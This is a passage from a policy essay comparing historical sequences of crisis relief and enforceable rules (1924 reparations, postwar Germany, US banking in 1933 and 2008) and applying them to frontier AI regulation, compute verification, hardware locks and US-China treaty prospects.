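The two sides exchanged these concessions at almost the same time. The German parliament passed the necessary laws on 29 August 1924, governments signed the agreements on 30 August, and France ordered its troops out of part of the Ruhr the same day.

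The agreements also made the penalty more predictable. The *Inter-Allied Agreement, signed at London, August 30, 1924*, published by the US State Department, allowed the Allies to impose sanctions only after the Reparation Commission had declared Germany in default. If the commission was divided, any member who had voted could appeal within eight days to three independent arbitrators, with an American presiding. Lenders would still have first claim on any money the sanctions produced. Private investors could therefore lend to Germany without fearing that a political dispute would wipe out their security.

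A further safeguard distinguished inability to pay from refusal. Germany met its obligation by paying marks into an account in Berlin. A committee then decided how much of the money it could convert into foreign currency without destabilising the mark, according to the US State Department's *Agreement between the Allied Governments and the German Government*. If the mark was weak, the Allies had to wait for their money, but Germany was not in breach.

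After a year, the official in charge reported that the budget was balanced, the mark was stable and payments were arriving regularly, according to Time. This was an improvement, but Germany was also borrowing heavily abroad, so the payments did not prove that it could make them without foreign loans. The plan lasted until 1930.

The Locarno treaties followed in October 1925. *What's the context* (2015), from a British government history blog, explains that Britain and Italy committed to act against any violation of Germany's borders with France and Belgium. Germany gave no such guarantee for its eastern borders. The western guarantee resembled the kind Walter recommends, though Britain and Italy did not station a joint force in advance.

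Germany sent troops into the Rhineland on 7 March 1936 and declared that the Locarno treaty no longer bound it. The US State Department's *Treaty of mutual guaranty between Germany, Belgium, France, Great Britain and Italy* records that the League of Nations' council found a violation twelve days later. Neither Britain nor Italy, the treaty's guarantors, used force.

Supporters of binding first could argue that France lost its leverage in 1924, when it gave up the right to act alone on reparations. But in 1936 France still had an army and allies with a treaty duty to help. It lacked the will to use them, and reversing the order of relief and rules eleven years earlier might not have changed that.

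### West Germany and the Coal and Steel Community

After the Second World War, the Allies imposed rules on Germany before trying to rebuild its economy. Their plan of March 1946 would have held German industry to roughly half of its 1938 level and capped steel production at 5.8 million tons a year. Until mid-1947, American commanders also had orders not to rehabilitate the economy beyond what the occupation needed. The Allies could enforce these limits because they governed Germany, but the limits also slowed recovery in neighbouring countries that needed German coal and machinery. In August 1947 Britain and the United States raised the steel limit for their zones to 10.7 million tons a year.

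The Marshall Plan, the American programme to rebuild Europe, began in 1948 and gave West Germany about $1.4 billion. Congress approved the money one year at a time. Each government that received grants had to pay an equivalent sum in its own currency into a fund that it could spend only with American approval. In June 1948 the western Allies also replaced the nearly worthless Reichsmark with the Deutsche Mark, and German officials lifted many price controls. Industrial output rose by about half in the next six months. Economists still disagree about how much of the recovery the aid caused, because the reforms came at the same time.

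The Allies kept much of their leverage throughout. Their troops remained in West Germany, they still limited its steel production, and from 1949 an international authority allocated the Ruhr's coal and steel.

In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting French and German coal and steel under a common authority. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the treaty in April 1951. The European Coal and Steel Community's High Authority could fine companies directly, without asking their governments. The maximum fine was 1% of annual turnover for withholding or falsifying information, and twice the value of the sales involved for breaking the rules on prices. Companies could appeal to a new court, and member states had to enforce the fines.

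The price penalty is strong by the deterrence condition used earlier. If a company sells steel worth *V* in breach of the rules, its gain can't exceed *V*. A fine of 2*V* therefore deters the sale if the chance of detection is at least 50%.

West Germany accepted these rules partly because they also bound France, and because they would replace controls that applied only to Germany. Binding both countries avoided the inequality that had undermined disarmament after Versailles. The best enforcement came after the economy had begun to recover, which supports stabilising first. But the Allies had kept their earlier controls, so they could still offer to lift them in return.

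### The American banking reforms of 1933 and 1934

On 6 March 1933, two days after taking office, President Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the United States to stop a panic. Congress passed an emergency law on 9 March, and banks began to reopen on 13 March. Each needed a licence, which officials gave only to banks they considered sound. Within two weeks, depositors had returned more than half of the cash they had hoarded.

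The government had stabilised the system with an enforceable requirement, and it added further rules while the banks still needed help. The Banking Act of 16 June, 102 days after the closure, created federal deposit insurance and gave banks a year to separate ordinary deposit-taking from most dealing in securities. An act of June 1934 regulated stock exchanges and created the Securities and Exchange Commission to police them.

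Congress could move quickly partly because Senator Carter Glass had been working on banking bills for several years, and a Senate investigation was exposing misconduct by leading bankers. Roosevelt also had large majorities. Without these advantages, a government that waited three months might have missed its chance to legislate.

Deposit insurance was a particularly useful form of relief because it was ongoing. A bank needed it every year to keep its customers, so the government could threaten to withdraw it if the bank behaved dangerously. The insurer also had to build capacity fast, because examiners had to assess nearly 8,000 state banks outside the Federal Reserve system before coverage began on 1 January 1934.

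### The 2008 rescue and the Dodd-Frank Act

In the next great banking crisis, much more of the relief came before the rules. Congress approved a $700 billion rescue fund on 3 October 2008. Less than two weeks later, the Treasury announced that it would invest $125 billion in nine large banks. The banks accepted conditions, including limits on executive pay, that generally lasted only while they held the government's money. In June 2009 ten large banks repaid $68 billion. President Obama did not sign the main reform law, the Dodd-Frank Act, until 21 July 2010.

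By then, the rescue fund had lost much of its value as leverage. The banks lobbied Congress while it wrote the act and regulators while they wrote the detailed rules. Three years after Obama signed the act, regulators had finished only about 40% of the required rules, according to the law firm Davis Polk. But stabilising first still allowed some reform. The act required regular stress tests, in which a large bank must show that it could survive a severe recession, and gave regulators a procedure for closing a failing financial company.

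Governments also agreed on Basel III, an international standard for how much capital banks should have. Wilkinson and colleagues count it and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, as lasting results of the crisis. Basel III raised the minimum for the safest kind of capital from 2% to 4.5% of risk-weighted assets and added a buffer of 2.5%. Regulators published it in December 2010 but phased it in until 2019, because forcing banks to raise capital suddenly might have led them to cut lending during the recovery. The standard binds a bank only once the bank's country has adopted it.

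#### Delay or haste?

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, defended quick legislation in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012). He argued that banks are well organised and always interested in the rules that affect them, while the public pays attention only after a crash. Legislators therefore have a short time to act before the banks regain the advantage and set about weakening the new law. On this view, waiting for calm usually produces a weaker law or none.

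Roberta Romano of Yale argued the opposite in *Regulating in the Dark*, also from 2012. Legislators in a crisis know little about its causes, so they tend to adopt proposals already prepared for other reasons. The resulting law can last for decades because it is hard to repeal. Romano would make such laws expire unless Congress reviewed and renewed them, and would give regulators more freedom to grant exemptions.

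Later events gave Coffee some support. In 2018 Congress exempted many medium-sized banks from the strictest rules. One of them, Silicon Valley Bank, failed in 2023, though its supervisors had also been slow to act on problems they knew about. Romano is right that haste can produce poor rules, but an expiry date might worsen the problem Coffee describes, because banks would only have to block renewal, which is easier than winning a repeal. A compulsory review after five years, with the law remaining in force unless Congress changed it, would address Romano's concern with less risk.

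| Shock | Relief | Enforceable rules | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruhr crisis, 1923 | Loan and French withdrawal, from August 1924 | Payment rules, August 1924; Locarno, October 1925 | Payment rules with relief; border guarantee about a year later |
| German defeat, 1945 | Marshall aid and currency reform, 1948 | Industrial limits, 1946; Coal and Steel Community treaty, 1951 | Harsh rules, then relief, then shared rules |
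| US banking panic, 1933 | Reopening of sound banks, March 1933 | Licences, March 1933; acts of June 1933 and June 1934 | Licences with relief; acts 3 and 15 months later |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | Rescue fund, October 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act, July 2010 | Rules 21 months after relief |

The length of the delay seems to matter less than what the government still controlled when it wrote the rules. The delay before West Germany's treaty was longer than the delay before Dodd-Frank, but the Allies still controlled West German steel at that point. These governments also differed in many ways besides timing, so the cases can't show that sequence alone produced the results.

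### Do auditors and evaluators have to come before duties on AI developers?

Paris, Walter and Fearon wrote about states and armed groups, and Coffee and Romano wrote about finance. None of them argues for a particular sequence in AI regulation, so applying their work to frontier developers is an inference. Wilkinson and colleagues, who do write about AI, argue that crises mostly speed up existing institutions. This is a reason to build institutions early, but not to delay every duty until they are in place.

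Some duties need very little new capacity. A developer doesn't need an auditor to report an escape by its agents, preserve its test records or tell the government which models it is training. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that private companies control most of the data on what AI systems can do and how they fail. Reporting duties would give public evaluators some of the information they need to learn their job, so it would be a mistake to delay these duties until the evaluators were ready.

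If a law forbids the release of a model that fails a safety test, somebody outside the company must be able to run the test and recognise a bad test. Otherwise an inexperienced auditor may certify a dangerous model, and the developer can cite the certificate in its defence. The government also needs its own evaluators, because officials who can't assess an audit have to trust an auditor that the company pays.

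Auditors may not appear until a law creates demand for them. Suppose an audit firm needs $8 million a year to employ enough specialists and earns $2 million per audit. It needs four clients. It can't rely on finding them if audits are voluntary, but a law requiring annual audits of twelve developers could support three such firms. Legislators can therefore pass an audit requirement now that takes effect later, as Illinois has done by starting its audits in 2028. The American deposit insurer's rush to examine banks in 1933 suggests that a fixed date can also help build institutions faster, though bank examination was already an established profession.

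A public evaluator could also act as Walter's guarantor while private auditors gain experience. CAISI, the federal testing centre, already has some of the necessary skill. But under Walter's conditions it would also need the power to punish a developer, or a firm promise from an agency that has it.

### Can a government afford to enforce the rules?

The largest frontier developers are not collapsing, so they can't easily claim to be too poor to comply. The greater danger may be that governments become too dependent on them to enforce anything.

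Wilkinson and colleagues describe some of this pressure. Britain's government promised to regulate AI but then concentrated on attracting American investment. In the European Union, industry pressure and fear of an American reaction helped shift attention from safety to competitiveness. Smaller economies worry that they could lose access to the best models if their rules are strict. These governments need something from the developers, which gives the developers some leverage over them.

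California has a more direct interest because it taxes the people who own and work for AI companies. In November 2025 its Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises legislators on the budget, linked strong income-tax revenue to stock-market enthusiasm about AI. If a developer listed its shares and Californians made $30 billion in taxable gains, the state would collect about $4 billion at its top rate of 13.3%. A lawsuit that frightened investors could reduce or postpone that revenue.

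A state also bears the whole loss of its own revenue but only part of the harm from an accident. If enforcing a rule cost California $2 billion in revenue and prevented an expected $10 billion of damage nationwide, 12% of it in California, the state would be $0.8 billion worse off and the country $8 billion better off. This is an argument for federal enforcement, though the federal government also collects taxes from AI companies and wants them to succeed.

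The structure of government can reduce the conflict between relying on an industry's tax revenue and enforcing rules against it. California's voters elect their attorney general separately from the governor, and the attorney general does not write the budget. Attorney General Rob Bonta's suit against OpenAI shows that revenue does not always stop a state from acting. A regulator can also rely less on general tax revenue by charging fees to the companies it supervises, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does, but its officials may still worry about an industry that pays for their jobs.

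#### Stock market listings

The planned listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would give regulators some new leverage. A listed company must tell investors about serious risks, and the Securities and Exchange Commission and shareholders can sue it if it misleads investors. A false safety claim might matter a lot to someone buying shares even if it mattered little to someone who uses a chatbot for emails.

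Once a developer is listed on a stock exchange, pension funds and ordinary savers may own part of it. An order to halt a release would then cost many voters money, and they would notice the fall in the share price sooner than any reduction in risk. If regulators expect this to weaken political support for enforcement, they have a reason to settle the developer's duties before its shares are widely held. But they shouldn't block a listing merely to gain leverage, because investors' demands for accurate information could make the developer easier to supervise.

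#### The fall in AI shares

The fall in technology shares in autumn 2026 makes these questions more urgent. The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American index, dropped 5.5% on 5 November to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' election victory would slow data centre construction.

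Officials could postpone regulation to avoid a deeper fall. They could also find enforcement easier, since voters who have lost money may be less impressed by an industry's promises. There is little evidence so far, but it does not suggest that enforcement stopped, as California sued OpenAI eleven days after the drop.

A downturn would also affect developers' incentives. A company that badly needs money loses more if negotiations fail, so it should concede more to a government that can help. But it also becomes impatient. In the numerical example based on Fearon's formula, raising the discount rate from 10% to 30% cuts the longest tolerable delay in detecting a violation from about 3.3 years to 1.1. Governments might therefore find it easier to get safety commitments from a struggling developer but harder to enforce them.

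Some developers might ask for a rescue. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief suggested a federal guarantee could help finance AI infrastructure, but soon said the company was not seeking one. If a government did offer loans or guarantees, the experience of 2008 suggests that it should write safety duties into the first agreement. It could release the money in stages as evaluators confirmed that the developer had taken steps such as securing its model weights or installing monitoring for its agents. A threat to withhold an instalment would be weak if the government could not let the developer fail, so it would also need a plan to keep essential services running without that company.

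Benefits that a developer needs every year could give a government more lasting leverage, as deposit insurance does with banks. The government could limit public contracts to developers that hold a current certificate from an approved auditor. Officials might misuse that power, as critics say the Pentagon did when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so the law would have to list the grounds for refusal and allow a quick appeal.

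## Can binding rules reach developers in rival countries?

A government can withhold contracts from a developer at home, but a developer in a rival country may not need them. Critics of binding rules argue that slowing one country's developers will let another country's developers take the lead. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) expect other nations to use any new American limits to catch up or race ahead, with disastrous results for national security.

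### Would rules give away a lead?

Suppose the leading country is *L* months ahead and a rule slows its progress by a fraction *s*, while its rival continues at full speed. The leader loses *s* months of its lead every month, so the lead lasts

*L*/*s* months

A country with a 12-month lead would lose it after 50 years under a reporting duty that slows progress by 2%, after four years under a rule that slows progress by 25%, and after one year under a complete pause. The objection that binding rules let rivals catch up is therefore weak against disclosure rules but strong against a long pause by one country alone.

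Estimates of the American lead differ. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues thought the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause. President Trump claimed a lead of at least a year in September 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

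The calculation also assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader. If Chinese developers partly copy American methods, slower American progress would slow them too. Evidence for the objection would have to show that the gap narrowed faster after a rule took effect than before, and that the rule, not a shortage of chips or money, caused the change. McBride and Thierer offer no such measurement. They wrote in January 2025, before California's law applied to anyone.

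### What the United States and China have said

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry also announced the channel. The quoted wording does not require either government to use the channel, so the agreement is weaker than the convention on reporting nuclear accidents that governments adopted after Chernobyl.

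Xi Jinping said that China and the United States both had the ability and responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* Trump, however, told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up American work to China.

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, in The Straits Times, reports that the Chinese account of the meeting also promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough.

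Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, gave the most specific promise in a television interview the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". These promises differ, because a single drone strike might count as a military decision but not as a major action. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* did not find the agreement in any written statement from the talks. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how it would work.

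Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails" and that both wanted moderate safety regulations (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). In Shenzhen he had also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". None of these written or spoken statements limits what a developer may train or release.

### What could an inspector see?

Most proposed treaties limit computing power, because inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can judge a model's abilities. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the inspectors' work into three tasks: tracking new chips, monitoring known sites and finding unknown ones.

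New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors, only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and three firms supply the specialised memory. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre.

At a known site, inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun parts of a training run to check the owner's account of it. If they still had doubts, they could have the power cut off. Periodic visits are possible with today's technology, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but they need a lot of staff. The most demanding audits, which include short-notice visits and continuous monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*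 (2026) proposes recording everything that passes between a group of chips and the outside world. This could help inspectors check what a declared site has been doing, but it would not reveal an undeclared one.

Hidden sites are the hardest problem. Researchers often measure their size in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The descriptions below come from Koopmanschap and Barten. The training times assume that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, about 40% of its maximum.

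| H100s | Power | Appearance from outside | Time to perform 10^26 operations | Time to perform 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling equipment, unusual on a building this small | 290 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 8 years | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container | 79 years | 290 days |

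In one test, a program that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records are of limited help, because factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power day and night.

These results assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to hide. Researchers at Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the rest but would still leave around a million unaccounted for. Intelligence agencies may do better than these public methods, but outsiders don't know by how much.

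Efficiency gains make all this harder. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need 10,000 in about two years and 1,000 in about four. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, each tenfold drop would take about 15 months. A fixed limit of 10^26 operations would therefore permit increasingly capable models.

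Officials could lower the limit to compensate, a power that Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) would give its proposed international agency. But smaller sites could then exceed the limit, and inspectors can't find those sites.

### A coalition that controls chips

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a treaty, led by the United States and China, to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task. The halt would last until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

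The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would need about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and five years to reach the upper one, so a small unmonitored cluster could do little harm on its own.

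The treaty would also forbid research that makes advanced AI more efficient, because it would eventually make the limits on computing ineffective. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that banning research is normally a bad idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

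Under the plan described in an essay by the MIRI Technical Governance Team, members of the coalition could use its computing clusters for beneficial work, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Outsiders could not buy advanced chips, the equipment to make them or time on members' machines. Members would also ban imports of outsiders' AI services so that a company could not profit by moving to a country without rules.

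If members had credible evidence of a secret project, they could demand an inspection within 24 hours. A country that kept pursuing superintelligence, whether or not it had joined, would face sanctions, then cyberattacks on the project, then seizure or destruction of its hardware. A member that wanted to leave would have to spend 12 months helping to disable its own large clusters.

This could work well against a small country that has few chips and depends on trade with members. It would work much less well against the United States or China, which would run the treaty's executive council. Neither could easily seize the other's data centres or make it disable them if it withdrew. If either broke the treaty, the real penalty would be that the other resumed development, much as the naval powers of the 1920s could resume building battleships. If China never joined, the coalition would lack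 the country most relevant to the competitiveness objection.

The proposal also has major drawbacks, some of which its supporters admit. It would mean giving up the American lead and forgoing useful AI, and it would create surveillance powers that a government could abuse. Several well-known models already exceed the 10^24 limit. Other proposals are less strict. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four specify limits on computing, and two of those set their ban at 10^27.

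In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a more modest version, in which countries could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their AI rules. Certified countries could keep developing frontier AI, so countries would have more reason to join, but the arrangement would do less to prevent a race among members.

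### Locking chips to a rule

Inspectors would have less to do if the chips could prove how their owners had used them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a second processor between each AI chip and the outside world and sealing both in a tamper-proof enclosure. The second processor could monitor all data passing in and out. It could sign a statement that a model had used fewer than, say, 10^26 operations, without revealing the exact number or anything else about the model. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase the secret key it needs to sign such statements.

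The processor could also enforce a rule by blocking any work that would break it. If the owner gives up the power to change the rule until a fixed date, the commitment is binding until then, and the processor can prove this to a rival.

The danger comes when the locks expire. Suppose countries A and B have both locked their chips until 30 June. If A renews on the last day and B does not, A is bound for another year while B can train whatever it likes. Each wants the other to renew first, so they may both let the locks lapse.

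They can largely avoid this by renewing early and in small steps. Suppose each lock has six months left, and every day both countries extend their locks by a day. If B stops, A stops as well. A's lock then ends at most one day after B's, and A has had almost six months to prepare while B was still locked. The countries could take turns going first, so that neither always bears the risk of the extra day.

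If A's extension were cancelled automatically unless A's chips received proof that B had renewed, A could escape the extension by keeping that proof from reaching its own chips.

Both countries would have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest either an open design that anyone can examine or two processors, one from each side, that must agree before the chip works. Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished devices in detail. If they tested one in every 1,000, the chance of catching at least one of 1,000 sabotaged devices would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. For 3,000 sabotaged devices, it would be 95%.

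In April 2025 only parts of this system existed. Nvidia sold chips that could encrypt their work and verify some facts about it, but not yet for jobs spread over several chips, such as frontier training. Engineers had also built open-source security components that a trusted design could use. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version of the full device was feasible, but expected early versions to compromise on security. In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten still described the methods for monitoring chips as proposed but unfinished. Even a perfect lock would not affect the millions of chips already in use without one, so inspectors would still have to find those.

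### Would governments sign, and should they?

Leicht considers a meaningful treaty nearly impossible before the most powerful systems arrive, because no government that could bring one about has enough reason to. If Washington wanted American developers to behave differently, it could pass a law at home. Most other governments have little to offer in return for American restraint. Verification would also require the United States and China to expose some of their most valuable secrets to each other.

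Leicht also sees timing as a problem, because governments change their minds about AI faster than diplomats can negotiate. The EU AI Act began as a technical law about consumer markets and almost failed when political leaders started to see AI as strategically important. A treaty that took five years to negotiate might have to survive several such changes.

The statements of 2026 mostly support Leicht, since Trump and Xi met three times that year without agreeing to any limit on AI development. But the claim that the United States needs nothing from other countries looks weaker than it did. In November Bessent called Chinese models dangerous and blamed them for AI-based attacks. That worry gives the United States some reason to want restrictions on Chinese developers, though Bessent's answer was to stay ahead of them. Washington could also try to change China's incentives by threatening to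 throttle its progress, as Salib proposed.

Leicht's argument is also no reason to put off work on verification. A register of the world's chips or a tested lock can't be created overnight, even though leaders at an emergency summit can agree on a limit that quickly. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and would start with transparency measures that could prepare the way for the treaty.

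McBride and Thierer think a treaty could do harm. They think authoritarian governments would probably not join, and that countries break such commitments when their security or prosperity is threatened. They argue that even people within one country disagree about what "safe" or "aligned" AI means, so rival governments could hardly agree on it. They also doubt that any country would give inspectors the access to models, data and code that monitoring would require.

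A limit on computing power avoids much of this, because governments can count operations without agreeing on what safe AI is. Inspectors could also check chips, power and network traffic without reading a model's weights. But the argument about cheating remains strong as long as a country might hide 10,000 chips or more. This is a reason for governments to test their inspection methods under an agreement with modest limits before they accept strict ones. McBride and Thierer think dialogue between countries on AI safety is wise, but they object to formally binding constraints.

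### Reaching abroad without a treaty

A state can already impose some rules on companies in other countries. Chinese companies could not legally buy the best American chips, but many appeared able to rent them in data centres in countries such as Malaysia, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to stop these rentals.

Its new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the data centre will give companies based in China, Russia or about 20 other places more than a set amount of computing power. That amount equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed assumed above, 750 chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, but 39 days to perform 10^24.

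The rule also covers chips already installed in a foreign data centre if the centre later starts renting them to such customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators already renting chips to these customers have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A Malaysian operator that wants to keep buying American chips has good reason to obey the American rule.

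The legal basis is uncertain. The department had previously advised that selling computing power as a service fell outside its rules, and supported a bill to give it more authority, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

Export controls limit how much computing power a foreign developer can get, and the June order against Anthropic's models showed that they can also cut foreigners off from a finished model. But they don't oblige a Chinese developer to test its models or report accidents. Washington could offer chips in return for accepting such duties, along the lines Belfield suggests, though China's need for them may shrink. Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of the chips they could still buy under licence because China was trying to build its own, though he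 thought it was probably many years behind (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times).

Governments can also use access to customers as leverage. The EU AI Act applies to any company that supplies a general-purpose model in the EU, so a Chinese developer that sells there has the same duties as an American one, and neither gains an advantage in that market. A company can avoid these duties by staying out of the EU, and the act then doesn't govern what it builds for customers at home. McBride and Thierer report that many AI companies have refused to release models to European consumers.
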